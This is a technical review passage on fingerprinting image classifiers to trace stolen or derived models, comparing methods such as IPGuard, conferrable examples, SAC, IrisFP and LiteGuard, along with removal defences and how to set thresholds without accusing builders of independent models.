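An imitation that gave the source's answer to every possible image would still match, because it would give both images in a pair the same label, however it computed that label. But a copier normally sends images like those the service is meant to classify, so the new model is trained to agree with the source only on such images. Optimised fingerprint images look nothing like them, and the two models can label them quite differently. A failed match on either feature-based test is therefore no evidence against extraction.

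The new model is more likely to share the source's mistakes on natural images and images close to them. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, attribute this to the training objective. An independent model learns to reproduce the true labels, while an extracted one learns to reproduce the source's labels, which are sometimes wrong. Four methods published between 2019 and 2023 compare models' answers instead of their features, and two methods from 2026 build on that work.

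### Points near a decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary consists of the inputs for which two classes tie for first place. Two separately trained classifiers can agree on most photographs and still have their boundaries in different places. IPGuard, the method of Cao and colleagues, looks for images just to one side of the source's boundary by minimising

max(0, Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k) + max(0, maxₜ Zₜ(x) − Zᵢ(x))

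Z stands for the source's logits, and t runs over all classes except i and j. The sum reaches zero when class j leads class i by at least k and no other class is ahead of i. The best version starts from a training photograph that the source labels i, and sets j to the class the source gives the lowest probability. A small k leaves the point so close to the boundary that light retraining can change its label, while a large k moves it deeper into class j, where independent models are more likely to give it the same label as the source.

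The optimisation needs the source's weights, but the suspect only has to return labels. The match score is the share of points that the suspect and the source label the same. Unlike the matching proportion for image pairs, this score compares the suspect's labels with the source's, so both models must have the same classes.

Cao and colleagues made 100 fingerprint points for a CIFAR-10 source classifier. They tested the points on 15 copies that they had fine-tuned, retrained or pruned, and on 80 independent classifiers, 50 of which had the source's architecture. The copies matched the source on at least 71% of the points, while the independent classifiers matched it on at most 9%.

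The IPGuard paper did not test extraction, in which a model is trained from scratch on the source's labels. When Lukas and colleagues did, IPGuard's points barely distinguished extracted models from independent ones. Extracted models matched the source on 17.6% of the points, and independent models matched it on 16.3%.

### Three suspects and ten points

An invented example with the five-flower service shows the difference. Each of the ten images below began as a photograph of the flower in the second column, which the optimiser altered until it just crossed the source model's decision boundary. The first suspect is a fine-tuned copy of the source, the second is an extracted model, and the third is an independent model.

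| Point | Original photograph | Source | Copied | Extracted | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rose | tulip | tulip | tulip | rose |
| 2 | tulip | rose | rose | tulip | tulip |
| 3 | daisy | sunflower | sunflower | sunflower | daisy |
| 4 | daisy | dandelion | dandelion | daisy | dandelion |
| 5 | sunflower | daisy | daisy | sunflower | sunflower |
| 6 | dandelion | sunflower | sunflower | sunflower | dandelion |
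| 7 | rose | daisy | rose | rose | rose |
| 8 | tulip | dandelion | dandelion | tulip | tulip |
| 9 | sunflower | dandelion | dandelion | dandelion | dandelion |
| 10 | dandelion | rose | rose | dandelion | dandelion |
| **Matches** | | | **9** | **4** | **2** |

Suppose an independent classifier matches on each point with probability 0.2, regardless of whether it matches on the others. It would match on nine or more points about four times in a million, so the copy stands out clearly. It would match on four or more 12% of the time, so the extracted model's score is weak evidence.

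More points would help if the extracted model matched twice as often as independent ones, but they would help little with rates as close as the 17.6% and 16.3% that Lukas and colleagues measured. Better points would help more, such as points 1, 3 and 6, which separate the extracted model from the independent one. Point 9 fools both models, and point 4 fools only the independent one. The investigator has to find good points in advance on other models, because picking them after seeing these suspects' answers would prove nothing.

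### Adversarial examples that carry over only to imitations

Lukas and colleagues do this by training the other models themselves. They train 18 models on the source's labels, as a copier would, and 18 independent models on the true labels. They then look for conferrable examples, which are adversarial examples that produce the same wrong label in the source and its imitations but not in independent models. The score for an image x and a wrong label t is

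conferrability = (share of imitations that answer t) × (1 − share of independent models that answer t)

The optimiser changes a photograph by at most ε per pixel. It raises a smooth version of the conferrability score, computed from the average outputs of the two groups of models, while keeping the source and its imitations in agreement. An example enters the fingerprint only if its conferrability on the 36 models is at least 0.95. Each group has 18 models, so an example that fails on one model scores at most 17/18, or about 0.944. Only examples that work on all 36 models therefore pass.

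The examples are less reliable on models that were not used to make them. At the smallest ε, unseen imitations gave the expected label 85% of the time and unseen independent models 42%, for an average conferrability of 0.49. A larger ε raised these rates to 98% and 75%, which narrowed the gap between them.

Independent models match so often partly because some mistakes are likely for any model. A model that misclassifies an altered cat will probably label it a dog, whatever the model's origin. At ε = 0.025, independent CIFAR-10 models matched on more than half the examples, and Lukas and colleagues set the cut-off at 75%. A 60% match on such a fingerprint is therefore unremarkable, although with IPGuard it would be overwhelming evidence that the suspect came from the source model.

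This method also needs only labels from the suspect. With 100 examples, it perfectly separated ten unseen extracted and independent CIFAR-10 models, with an AUC of 1.0 against 0.63 for IPGuard. It failed when the copier took a model pre-trained on other images and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 photographs labelled by the source model. It also failed when the copier used adversarial training from scratch, which a copier might choose to remove the fingerprint.

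The preparation requires training many models when there is a pool of candidates. Seven candidates with the same classes would need 18 imitations each and could share one set of 18 independent models, for a total of 144 models to train before the first query.

### Correlations between answers

IPGuard and conferrable examples can't test a suspect with new classes, because the expected label no longer exists. SAC, short for sample correlation, avoids this by comparing how similar a model's answers to different images are to one another. Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, send n images to the source and compute the cosine similarity between every two of its output vectors:

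Cᵢⱼ = (oᵢ · oⱼ) / (‖oᵢ‖ ‖oⱼ‖)

They do the same for the suspect and average the absolute differences between the two tables:

distance = Σᵢⱼ |Cᵢⱼ(suspect) − Cᵢⱼ(source)| / n²

A small distance indicates that the suspect was derived from the source. Both tables are n by n, regardless of how many classes each model has. Suppose a source with three classes outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for two images, which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A suspect with two classes outputs (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8) for the same images, with a similarity of 0.61. The distance over this pair of images is 0.19.

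Easy photographs make poor fingerprints here too, so one version of SAC uses training images that both the source model and a few imitations of it misclassify. The other uses CutMix, which pastes a patch of one photograph into another, and flips some of the results to make them harder. The CutMix version needs only about 100 ordinary images and the source's outputs, not its weights or any extra models. Preparing it for CIFAR-10 took 4.45 seconds, compared with about seven hours for conferrable examples.

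Guan and colleagues gave the owner and the copier separate halves of the training data and trained five models for each attack and architecture. These are the AUCs for CIFAR-10:

| How the suspect was made | IPGuard | Conferrable examples | SAC, misclassified images | SAC, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Extracted from labels | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
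| Extracted from probabilities | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Extracted, then adversarially trained | 0.54 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| New classes, all layers fine-tuned | not possible | not possible | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row matters most for tracing because the zero-feature method missed models that were fully fine-tuned on a new task. But the evidence is narrow. In that row, the suspects moved from CIFAR-10 to ten classes of the similar CIFAR-100, and all the models had VGG architectures. The AUC of 1.00 also doesn't show how far apart the scores are, since, as Cao and colleagues point out, AUC reaches 1 as soon as every derived model outscores every independent one. Guan and colleagues leave the best cut-off for future work.

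SAC normally needs probabilities. If the suspect returns only labels, Guan and colleagues replace each label with a vector that puts most of the weight on that class and spreads the rest evenly. Two images with the same label then have a similarity of 1, and any two with different labels have the same lower similarity, so the table shows only which images share a label.

This detected extraction with an AUC of 1.0. But for fully fine-tuned suspects with new classes, the AUC was 0.0, because every independent model scored as closer to the source than every derived one. An investigator relying on the score would have accused the builders of the independent models.

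The same technique later reached another field, in *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024).

### Ordinary photographs that identify a family

The methods so far verify a claim about one source. *Fingerprinting Classifiers With Benign Inputs* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2023), the journal version of *FBI*, also identifies a source within a pool of candidates, using unaltered photographs. The method treats a model and all its variants as a family and tries to identify the suspect's family. It needs the candidates' outputs but not their weights.

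When the suspect is certain to be a model on file, the investigator works by elimination. They choose the photograph whose answer should leave the fewest candidate families, send it to the suspect, discard every model that would have answered differently, and repeat. With 35 ImageNet models and their variants on file, five queries were enough even when the suspect returned only its top label. When it returned its top five, one query was enough in 90% of cases.

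Elimination is fragile outside that setting. If the suspect is a variant that the investigator doesn't have, one changed answer can discard the true family. For this case Maho and colleagues measure a statistical distance instead. With label-only access, they record for each photograph whether each model is right or wrong, and compute

D = 1 − I(Z, Y) / H(Z, Y)

Y is the candidate's record and Z is the suspect's. I is their mutual information, or how much you can learn about one record from the other, and H is their joint entropy. The result ranges from 0 for identical records to 1 for unrelated ones.

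Suppose both models are right on 45 of 100 photographs and both are wrong on another 45. On the remaining ten, each model is right on five that the other gets wrong. The mutual information is 0.53 bits and the joint entropy is 1.47 bits, so D is 0.64 even though the models agree on 90% of the images. Unrelated records with the same accuracy would agree on only half the images and have a D of 1.

Very hard photographs are no better than easy ones, because models answer them almost at random. Maho and colleagues identify a family using the photographs on which the known models disagree most. Without this selection, even unrelated models rarely had a distance of 1.

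They tested identification with 30 of the 35 models in the pool and used the other five as sources of unknown suspects. They repeated the test 20 times, drawing a new five each time. They set the cut-off so that the method named at most 5% of the unknown suspects. With 200 photographs, the method gave no wrong names to suspects whose family was in the pool and abstained on about 10% of them.

That is much better than the 19% false attributions that image pairs produced when the source was missing, but the task was easier. Every suspect had the same 1,000 classes as the candidates and was a lightly modified variant of a known model. Maho and colleagues assume that the copier can't train a model from scratch, so their results don't cover extraction. However, an extracted model that repeats the source's mistakes should also be closer to the source.

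### IrisFP

The current methods are designed to keep IPGuard's low false-match rate on models that have changed much more. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places each fingerprint image near the point where all the source's decision boundaries meet. With C classes, it optimises the image until the source gives one chosen class a probability of 1/C + τ and divides the rest equally among the others. This output has a Gini coefficient of exactly τ. With ten classes and τ = 0.3, the chosen class has 0.40 and each of the others 0.067. An image near a single boundary might instead have 0.40 for one class and 0.38 for another, and a slight change to the model could reverse their order.

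The optimiser uses each such image as a seed to make a small group of slightly altered versions, each with its own randomly chosen target class. An independent model will tend to give all these near-identical images the same label, while a derived model should reproduce the pattern of different target classes.

Geng and colleagues then try the groups on nine derived and nine independent models and keep those that separate the two sets best. Each group gets its own cut-off, which lies closer to the set whose scores vary less. If derived models match on 90% of a group's images with a standard deviation of 0.1, and independent models on 30% with 0.2, the cut-off is

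(0.9/0.1 + 0.3/0.2) / (1/0.1 + 1/0.2) = 0.70

A suspect passes a group of five images if it matches on at least four. The final score is the share of groups it passes. The suspect only needs to return labels, and the standard test uses 40 groups, or 200 queries.

The main experiment had 120 derived and 120 independent test models for each source. The derived ones came from six modifications, with 20 models each: fine-tuning, pruning, distillation, adversarial training, pruning followed by fine-tuning, and added noise followed by fine-tuning. These are the AUCs for a ResNet-18 source:

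| Dataset | IPGuard | Best of four earlier methods | IrisFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.675 | 0.799 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.654 | 0.806 | 0.916 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.721 | 0.845 | 0.940 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.471 | 0.820 | 0.854 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.726 | 0.823 | 0.874 |

IrisFP also ranked first on all five datasets when the source model was a MobileNet-V2, and on Tiny-ImageNet when it was a ViT, a newer design. At an AUC of 0.916, a randomly chosen independent model still scores higher than a randomly chosen derived one in about one of every twelve comparisons.

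Adversarially trained copies are the hardest to identify. On CIFAR-10, IrisFP had an AUC of 0.929 against them, while none of the earlier methods exceeded 0.531. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, IrisFP fell to 0.545, little better than guessing. The nine derived models used to choose the groups had also been fine-tuned, distilled or adversarially trained, so the results for those three modifications show how the method handles new examples of a known change, not an unexpected kind of change.

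### LiteGuard

The method described in *LiteGuard* doesn't specify in advance what a fingerprint image should do. It learns each image together with a small verifier, a function that turns the suspect's output y into a score between 0 and 1:

v(y) = σ(w · y)

Here w has one weight per output, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the image and w together until derived models score near 1 and independent ones near 0. The match score is the average over 100 such pairs of image and w. Computing it requires the suspect's full output, and because w has a fixed length, the suspect must have as many outputs as the source.

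An earlier method, MetaV, trained all the images with one large shared verifier and needed many example models to avoid overfitting, or learning the quirks of the examples instead of a general difference. LiteGuard trains each pair of image and verifier separately. It also saves snapshots of the models partway through their training and uses them as extra examples, with almost no extra computation. In the main experiment, it learned from only the source, one independent model and their snapshots.

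The test set contained 91 derived models (the source plus 15 versions made with each of six modifications) and 100 independent ones. On CIFAR-100, LiteGuard had an AUC of 0.936, compared with 0.845 for the best earlier method, 0.708 for IPGuard and 0.676 for MetaV. It also beat MetaV on four tasks outside image classification, including predicting molecular properties and generating weather data.

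Geng and colleagues and *LiteGuard* both report CIFAR-100 results by modification:

| Modification | IrisFP | LiteGuard | IPGuard, in LiteGuard's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.953 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Distillation | 0.927 | 0.786 | 0.581 |
| Adversarial training | 0.758 | 0.980 | 0.561 |
| All six | 0.916 | 0.936 | 0.708 |

The columns for IrisFP and LiteGuard come from different experiments, with different suspects and numbers of queries, so small differences between them mean little. IPGuard's overall AUC here is far below its perfect separation in 2019 because it does little better than guessing on distilled copies, although it still detects fine-tuned ones almost perfectly.

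Distillation is the modification closest to extraction, and LiteGuard did worse on distilled models than an earlier method, which scored 0.816. On a protein-prediction task, LiteGuard's AUC for distilled models was only 0.534. Its verifier learns from snapshots of the source model, which may help it recognize models whose weights have drifted from the source's more than models that never had those weights.

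### Choosing a method

The investigator's choice depends mainly on what the suspect returns, whether it has the source's classes, and how its builder may have derived it:

| Suspected derivation | Suspect returns probabilities | Suspect returns labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen layers, new classes | Zero-feature images; SAC as a second test | Image pairs |
| Fine-tuned layers, new classes | SAC | No reliable method among these |
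| Modified copy, same classes | LiteGuard | Ordinary photographs for a pool; IPGuard or IrisFP for one source |
| Extraction, same classes | SAC | Conferrable examples or IrisFP |

Limited access to the candidate model can also narrow the choice of fingerprint. IPGuard, IrisFP, LiteGuard and conferrable examples need the candidate's weights to compute gradients. An investigator who can see only the candidate's outputs can still use ordinary photographs or the CutMix version of SAC.

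When the kind of derivation is unknown and the classes are the same, ordinary photographs are a sensible start because one set of queries covers the whole pool of candidates. The investigator can then test the leading candidate with a method suited to extraction. If the photographs do not identify a source, extraction remains possible, so it is still worth using the second test on the candidates that matter most to the case.

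## How retraining and feature-distance defences defeat the match

Zero-feature images and image pairs both work only if the suspect computes nearly the same features as its source. Further training of the copied layers changes those features, though builders usually do it only to make the classifier more accurate. Some builders change the features deliberately, either to protect the classifier from attacks that exploit its source or to hide where it came from.

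### How much drift each method tolerates

After retraining, the suspect's features for an image x are

F(x) = T(x) + Δ(x)

T(x) is the source's feature list for image x, and Δ(x) is the drift that retraining adds to it. The length of Δ(x) is the neuron distance for that image. If x gives zero features in the source, it gives Δ(x) in the suspect, so the logits become W · Δ(x) + B instead of just the biases B.

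A small drift can ruin a zero-feature match. Suppose a five-class suspect has equal biases and the drift raises one class's logit by 0.54. That class then has a probability of 0.30, and G reaches the suggested cut-off of 0.1. A rise of 2 gives a probability of 0.65 and a G of 0.45. With 1,000 classes, G would reach the same cut-off only after a rise of 4.7.

For an image pair, the source's features cancel, so the suspect's features for the two images differ only by the difference in drift, Δ(x′) − Δ(x). Equal drift therefore cancels too. If retraining added the same numbers to every image's features, pairs would still match but zero-feature images would stop working. Pairs can also match after some unequal drift, because only the top label has to agree. But the features of a photograph and an optimised pattern probably drift differently, so this advantage may be small. Neither Wang and colleagues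 nor Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on the same fine-tuned suspects.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does

The zero-feature method missed Wang and colleagues' partly frozen traffic-sign suspect and their fully fine-tuned flower suspect. Its images were designed to favour no class, but G was above 0.839 for both suspects. If all classes except the top one are equally likely, that means a top probability of about 0.85 or more.

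Ten of the traffic-sign suspect's layers are still exact copies of VGG16's, and an investigator could target the tenth. Wang and colleagues altered photographs to reproduce another image's features at a chosen layer, and they fooled this suspect most often at layer ten, in 43.7% of targeted attempts. The layers after it had changed, and the features of earlier layers were harder to reproduce with small alterations. An image pair made for layer ten should therefore still match, whereas a zero-feature image made for that layer could produce a very uneven output after passing through six more layers.

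Fine-tuning can change a model a little or a lot. Wang and colleagues followed PyTorch's tutorial to fine-tune every layer of ResNet18 to tell ants from bees, training for 25 epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.001. An attack built on the original ResNet18 still succeeded 87.4% of the time, compared with 88.0% for a version with frozen layers. The flower suspect was trained for 150 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, and the equivalent attack succeeded 1.1% of the time.

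Those percentages exaggerate the difference, because with two classes any wrong label is the target label. A fairer figure for the flower suspect is 37.25%, the rate at which altered images received any wrong label. The ants-and-bees attack still did much better, and with smaller changes to the images, probably because short training at a low learning rate had barely changed the features. Wang and colleagues give no G for this suspect, so it is unclear whether zero-feature images would have identified it.

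Chen and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning more systematically for label-only image pairs, fine-tuning the last one to five blocks of layers in each source. Identification generally became less accurate as they fine-tuned more blocks. The leading candidate's margin, measured by eccentricity, shrank considerably for DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and ResNet18, but less for AlexNet and the VGG models.

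Their proposed explanation is batch normalisation, which the first three models use between their convolution layers. Batch normalisation rescales each feature using a running mean and variance of the data. Fine-tuning gradually replaces those statistics with ones from the new dataset, which can shift the features even if the weights change little. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the same three models also have connections that skip layers, which AlexNet and VGG lack. Fine-tuning with the statistics held fixed would help separate the two explanations.

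The learning rate also complicates the trend, because Chen and colleagues used 0.001 for up to three blocks but 0.00001 for four or five, to keep training stable. They suggest that the lower rate limited the drift and may have made identification easier again. The number of blocks isn't comparable between sources either, since five blocks make up all of ResNet18 but less than a third of MobileNetV2.

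Whether a builder has reason to fine-tune depends on the source. These are the average accuracies of the suspects that classified 100 kinds of object:

| Blocks fine-tuned | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.71% | 29.30% | 60.52% | 68.42% |
| Last one | 57.86% | 57.28% | 59.95% | 62.64% |
| Last two | 58.32% | 48.02% | 54.52% | 65.70% |
| Last five | 34.30% | 44.35% | 39.86% | 51.31% |

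Fine-tuning one block nearly doubled the accuracy for AlexNet and VGG16, whose fingerprints withstand fine-tuning best. It slightly reduced accuracy for the two sources with more fragile fingerprints. This pattern would help an investigator, but it doesn't hold for every task. On a task with ten kinds of object, fine-tuning five blocks of ResNet18 raised accuracy from 88.02% to 94.67%.

### The neuron-distance defence

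Wang and colleagues designed a defence that moves the suspect's features away from the source's on purpose. Its main aim was to stop attackers from using a public source model to fool the suspect, so a builder can have an honest reason to use it. They start with a finished suspect, unfreeze every layer and retrain on the same data to

minimise the cross-entropy loss, subject to Σₓ ‖ |W| ∘ (T(x) − F(x)) ‖₂ > D

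The sum runs over the training images, and T and F are the source's and suspect's features at the last copied layer. |W| holds one number per feature, the total size of the weights that lead from it to the next layer. The symbol ∘ denotes element-by-element multiplication, so differences in influential features count more. D is the threshold, which the builder can raise as long as accuracy remains acceptable.

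Suppose an image has source features (3, 1) and suspect features (1, 2), and the two features have outgoing weights of 2 and 0.5. The differences are 2 and −1, which become 4 and −0.5 after weighting, so the distance is 4.03. If the larger difference were in the feature with the smaller weight, with differences of 1 and −2, the distance would be 2.24.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on two suspects that had frozen layers before the defence:

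| | 65 faces (VGG-Face) | 1,000 irises (VGG16) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 98.55% | 88.27% |
| Accuracy after | 95.69% | 91.0% |
| Targeted attacks that succeed after | 30.87% | 12.6% |
| Average G for the true source before | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| Average G for the true source after | above 0.9846 | above 0.9846 |

Before the defence, targeted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on both suspects. Retraining the face suspect took two hours, compared with several minutes for normal training. That is still a short time for a builder who wants to hide a source, and they only have to do it once.

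With 65 classes, G can't exceed 64/65, or 0.98462, so the face suspect's average is practically at its maximum. An average above 0.9846 means the top class had at least 99.95% of the probability on average. The figure is less extreme for the iris suspect, whose maximum is 0.999. An output split equally among 15 of the 1,000 irises would have a G of 0.985.

The face suspect's new score is also much higher than its scores of 0.443 to 0.501 for wrong candidates before the defence, possibly because a zero-feature image now produces features equal to the drift. If the large drift enforced on the training photographs carries over to such images, their features will be large and push the logits far apart.

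Wang and colleagues don't report the retrained suspects' scores for the other candidates. If those scores stayed near 0.5 for the face suspect, the true source would stand out because its G is unusually high, and an investigator who looked only for low values would miss it. If they all rose to the maximum, an investigator couldn't use G to identify the source.

The attack results suggest that some trace of the source remained. Images designed on VGG-Face still hit the target in 30.87% of attempts, compared with about 1.6% for choosing at random among the 64 other people. An altered photograph and its target image closely resemble one of Chen and colleagues' pairs, since they have similar source features and should get the same label. Before treating such a success rate as evidence, an investigator would need to know how often images designed on the wrong candidates succeed.

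A large neuron distance doesn't guarantee that a fingerprint will fail. Suppose retraining divided every feature by ten and multiplied the final layer's weights by ten. The suspect would classify every image exactly as before, and zero-feature images would still produce zeros, but the weighted distance from the source would be nine times the weighted length of the source's features. The measured G values show that the retraining did more than rescale, but another builder could reach a high threshold without hiding the source as effectively.

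### Image pairs under two defences

Chen and colleagues later tested the defence against their label-only image pairs. They used 21 suspects that classified ten kinds of object, three for each of seven sources, and replaced the threshold with a reward for distance:

minimise cross-entropy loss − λ · neuron distance, with λ = 0.000001

They also tested input distortion, which leaves the suspect's weights alone. It cropped each incoming image at random to 85% of its area and enlarged the result to the original size. The last three columns show how many of the 21 sources they identified with pairs made at different depths:

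| Defence | Suspects' average accuracy | Last copied block | Second-last block | Third-last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 21 | 20 | 15 |
| Random cropping | 72.3% | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Neuron distance | 79.1% | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Guessing among seven candidates would identify the source of three of the 21 suspects on average. If the suspects were independent, guessing would get seven or more right about 2% of the time, and five or more about 17% of the time. Suspects that share a source aren't independent, so the 2% overstates the evidence. The pairs may still have kept a weak signal at the last block, but the results from earlier blocks are close to chance.

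Chen and colleagues tried earlier blocks, hoping the defences would affect them less, but this didn't help with either defence. Earlier layers are less specific to one source, which is why the number fell from 21 to 15 even without a defence. Wang and colleagues also found that their retraining changed the layers before the one it targeted.

The pairs didn't identify the source of 14 suspects. Chen and colleagues count only correct identifications, so their result doesn't show how often the defence caused a match to the wrong candidate rather than no match. The difference matters to an investigator because a wrong match could lead to a false accusation, while no match would leave the case open.

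Accuracy was 79.1% with the defence, compared with 77.5% for frozen suspects. Ordinary fine-tuning improved it much more, to 87.3% with the last block fine-tuned and 92.4% with the last five, averaged over the same seven sources on the same task. The training settings may differ, but a builder who chose the defence over fine-tuning the last five blocks seems to have given up about 13 percentage points of accuracy.

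The defence retrains every layer, which could weaken the fingerprint even without the distance term. Neither team tested this by retraining the same suspects for the same time without that term. If ordinary retraining accounts for most of the fall from 21 to seven, many models whose builders never tried to hide anything will be nearly as hard to trace.

### Distorting the input

Cropping works against fingerprints because an optimised image depends on a precise pattern of pixels. A provider can add it to a running service without retraining. In Chen and colleagues' test, however, cropping lowered accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and the pairs still identified 13 sources.

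Wang and colleagues tested their misclassification attack against another distortion, in which the provider removes pixels at random, classifies the image three times and returns the majority label. With about 40% of the pixels removed, the face suspect's accuracy fell to 91.4% and the success rate of targeted attacks fell to 30.3%. Removing just 2% of the pixels lowered the iris suspect's accuracy to 51.93%, so how much distortion a provider can use depends on the task.

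An investigator can sometimes work around distortion. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can apply the same random removal while designing an image, so that the finished image still works after it. An investigator could similarly design fingerprints by minimising the average feature distance over many random crops, though Chen and colleagues didn't test pairs made this way. They can also send the same fingerprint image several times. If the label keeps changing, the service may be distorting its inputs at random, which makes a failed match weaker evidence against derivation.

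Wang and colleagues suggest a third defence, in which a provider combines several classifiers built on different sources and returns the majority label. An image designed for one source would then directly affect only one vote. They didn't test how this defence changes fingerprint scores. Identifying such a suspect correctly would mean naming all of its sources.

### Deliberate removal of fingerprints

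The neuron-distance defence hides the source as a side effect, whereas *REMOVALNET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies retraining meant to stop an owner from recognising a stolen copy. This retraining changes the copy's features and decision boundaries, and is designed to preserve its accuracy.

They tested it on five image datasets against IPGuard and three other fingerprinting methods. ModelDiff compares the distances between a model's own outputs, and ZEST compares simple approximations of two models. DeepJudge compares the outputs of their internal layers, which requires access to the suspect's weights. Yao and colleagues report that the owner recognised all ten copies in every group they had fine-tuned, pruned or distilled, and none of the ten after removal. These are the averages for CIFAR-10, where the original model had an accuracy of 90.58%:

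| Model tested | Accuracy | IPGuard points matched | Distance between layer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with half its layers fine-tuned | 88.21% | 88.5% | 0.01 |
| Distilled copy | 86.37% | 88.5% | 0.04 |
| Copy after removal | 87.17% | 6.1% | 12.62 |
| Independent model | 86.69% | 1.0% | 10.72 |

The last column is a form of neuron distance, because it compares the two models' outputs at one layer for the same inputs. After removal, the copies were at least as far from the original as independently trained models were. Zero-feature images and image pairs would probably fail on these copies too, although Yao and colleagues tested neither method.

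The individual scores are more mixed than the result of none in ten suggests. In one test with a classifier for smiling faces, ZEST's average distance after removal was 21.6, below the cut-off of 23.9, so the model still looked like a copy by that measure. It also looked like a copy by a second ZEST measure. An investigator who applies several fingerprinting methods could therefore still catch some disguised copies, provided they account for the extra chances of a false match.

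*Rethinking Removal Attack and Fingerprinting Defense for Model Intellectual Property Protection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that alters a copy's weights without retraining it. On an AlexNet classifier, the attack reduced the IPGuard match from 100% to 39.1%, while accuracy fell only from 88.33% to 87.61%. Ordinary retraining of all the layers left the match at 79.5%.

A cut-off measured on suitable independent models might still flag the copy with the 39.1% match. In IPGuard's original test, independent classifiers matched on at most 9% of the points, though an investigator couldn't simply reuse that limit because the two experiments used different models and points. By contrast, the match for the CIFAR-10 copies in the table above fell close to the level of independent models.

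Zhang and colleagues also propose a fingerprint computed from the model's weights. Its similarity stayed at 100% under their own attack and above 97% after pruning and fine-tuning, while two comparisons between independently trained models gave 2.5% and 6.3%. In a simulation, a copier who knew the method could push the similarity below 50% only by changing so much of the model that its accuracy fell to 31.69%. The main limitation is that the method needs the suspect's weights, so it can't test a classifier that is available only through an API.

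*FIT-Print* (2025) instead checks how closely a suspect reproduces a target fingerprint chosen by the owner. It reports two tests in which a copier who knows the method fine-tunes the model to remove the fingerprint. The error rates remained low enough to identify the copies. This suggests that the method can withstand fine-tuning, but it doesn't establish that the fingerprint would survive the other removal attacks.

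### Fingerprints with no reported neuron-distance test

Zero-feature images and image pairs have failed against neuron-distance retraining in published tests. The papers that introduced IPGuard, conferrable examples, SAC and identification with ordinary photographs report no such test. Neither does the newer work by Geng and colleagues and in *LiteGuard*, although *LiteGuard* assumes that a copier may disguise a stolen model before offering it as a service. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* requires a fingerprint to survive any modification that preserves performance. That could include neuron-distance retraining, but the paper reports no result for it.

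These methods may hold up better because they compare the models' answers, while the defence constrains only their features. A model can change its features substantially and still make many of the same mistakes. But retraining every layer can also move the decision boundaries, and the removal results for IPGuard show that a copy can lose its boundary fingerprint without losing much accuracy.

SAC would be the most useful method to test first, because it has already identified fully fine-tuned suspects with new classes. It could be applied to suspects like the 21 from Chen and colleagues, and to versions retrained for the same time without the distance term. Comparing the results with those for independent classifiers trained for the same task would show whether any remaining similarity comes from the source or just from the task.

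## Calibrating the test and judging an accusation

To decide whether to make an accusation, an investigator compares the match score with a threshold. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* uses a typical rule, which classifies a suspect as pirated if the share of matching answers is at least θ, a number between 0 and 1. The value of θ determines how often builders who copied nothing are accused.

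### Setting the threshold

Each threshold has a true-positive rate, the share of known derivatives that the test flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of known independent models that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. Godinot and colleagues compute each rate separately for every source model and then average over the sources. An investigator with a pool of candidates should also look at the separate rates, because the average false-positive rate can be low even if one candidate's fingerprint matches almost any model.

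Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe three ways to choose θ. Their thresholds for conferrable examples, the adversarial images meant to fool only a source and its imitations, were:

| Threshold | How to set it | CIFAR-10 | Ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Highest score of any independent model | 28% | 14% |
| Mixed | Average over independent and extracted models | 57.5% | 30% |
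| Extracted | Lowest score of any model extracted from the source | 87% | 46% |

The independent threshold catches the most derivatives, but another independent model can also exceed it. If 19 independent models set the threshold and a twentieth comes from the same population, the twentieth has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. The extracted threshold protects independent builders better, but a thief can escape detection by altering the copy slightly. Liu and colleagues consider the mixed threshold the most sensible for real use.

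A threshold's error rates can't be measured on the same models used to set it. A threshold just above the highest of 20 independent scores gives no false positives on those 20 models, even if it gives many on others. Geng and colleagues measure performance on models they didn't use to choose fingerprints and thresholds. They choose fingerprints by ranking them on Cohen's d, the gap between the average match rates of derived and independent models divided by the typical spread of rates within each group.

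*LiteGuard* lists harms a false accusation can cause, including mistaken legal claims, unnecessary compliance work and damaged reputations. It therefore makes sense to set a tolerable false-positive rate first and accept the true-positive rate that results. Godinot and colleagues follow this approach, reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

### Independent models that resemble the source

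The false-positive rate also depends on which independent models the investigator tests. IPGuard cleanly separated copies from independent classifiers in its original experiment. But *FIT-Print* compared source models with independent ones 144 times, and IPGuard flagged 30.6% of the comparisons and SAC 39.6%.

The hardest cases are models that resemble the source for innocent reasons. For example, two companies might download the same flower photographs and each train a ResNet on them. In *DeepCore*, Sun, Zhang and Li (2024) call such models homologous, meaning trained independently but with a similar architecture or similar data. They tested 21 homologous models, 10 with the source's ResNet architecture and 11 with a different one. The overlap with the source's training data ranged from none to all of it. They also made 80 derived models by pruning, fine-tuning, adversarial training and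 extraction.

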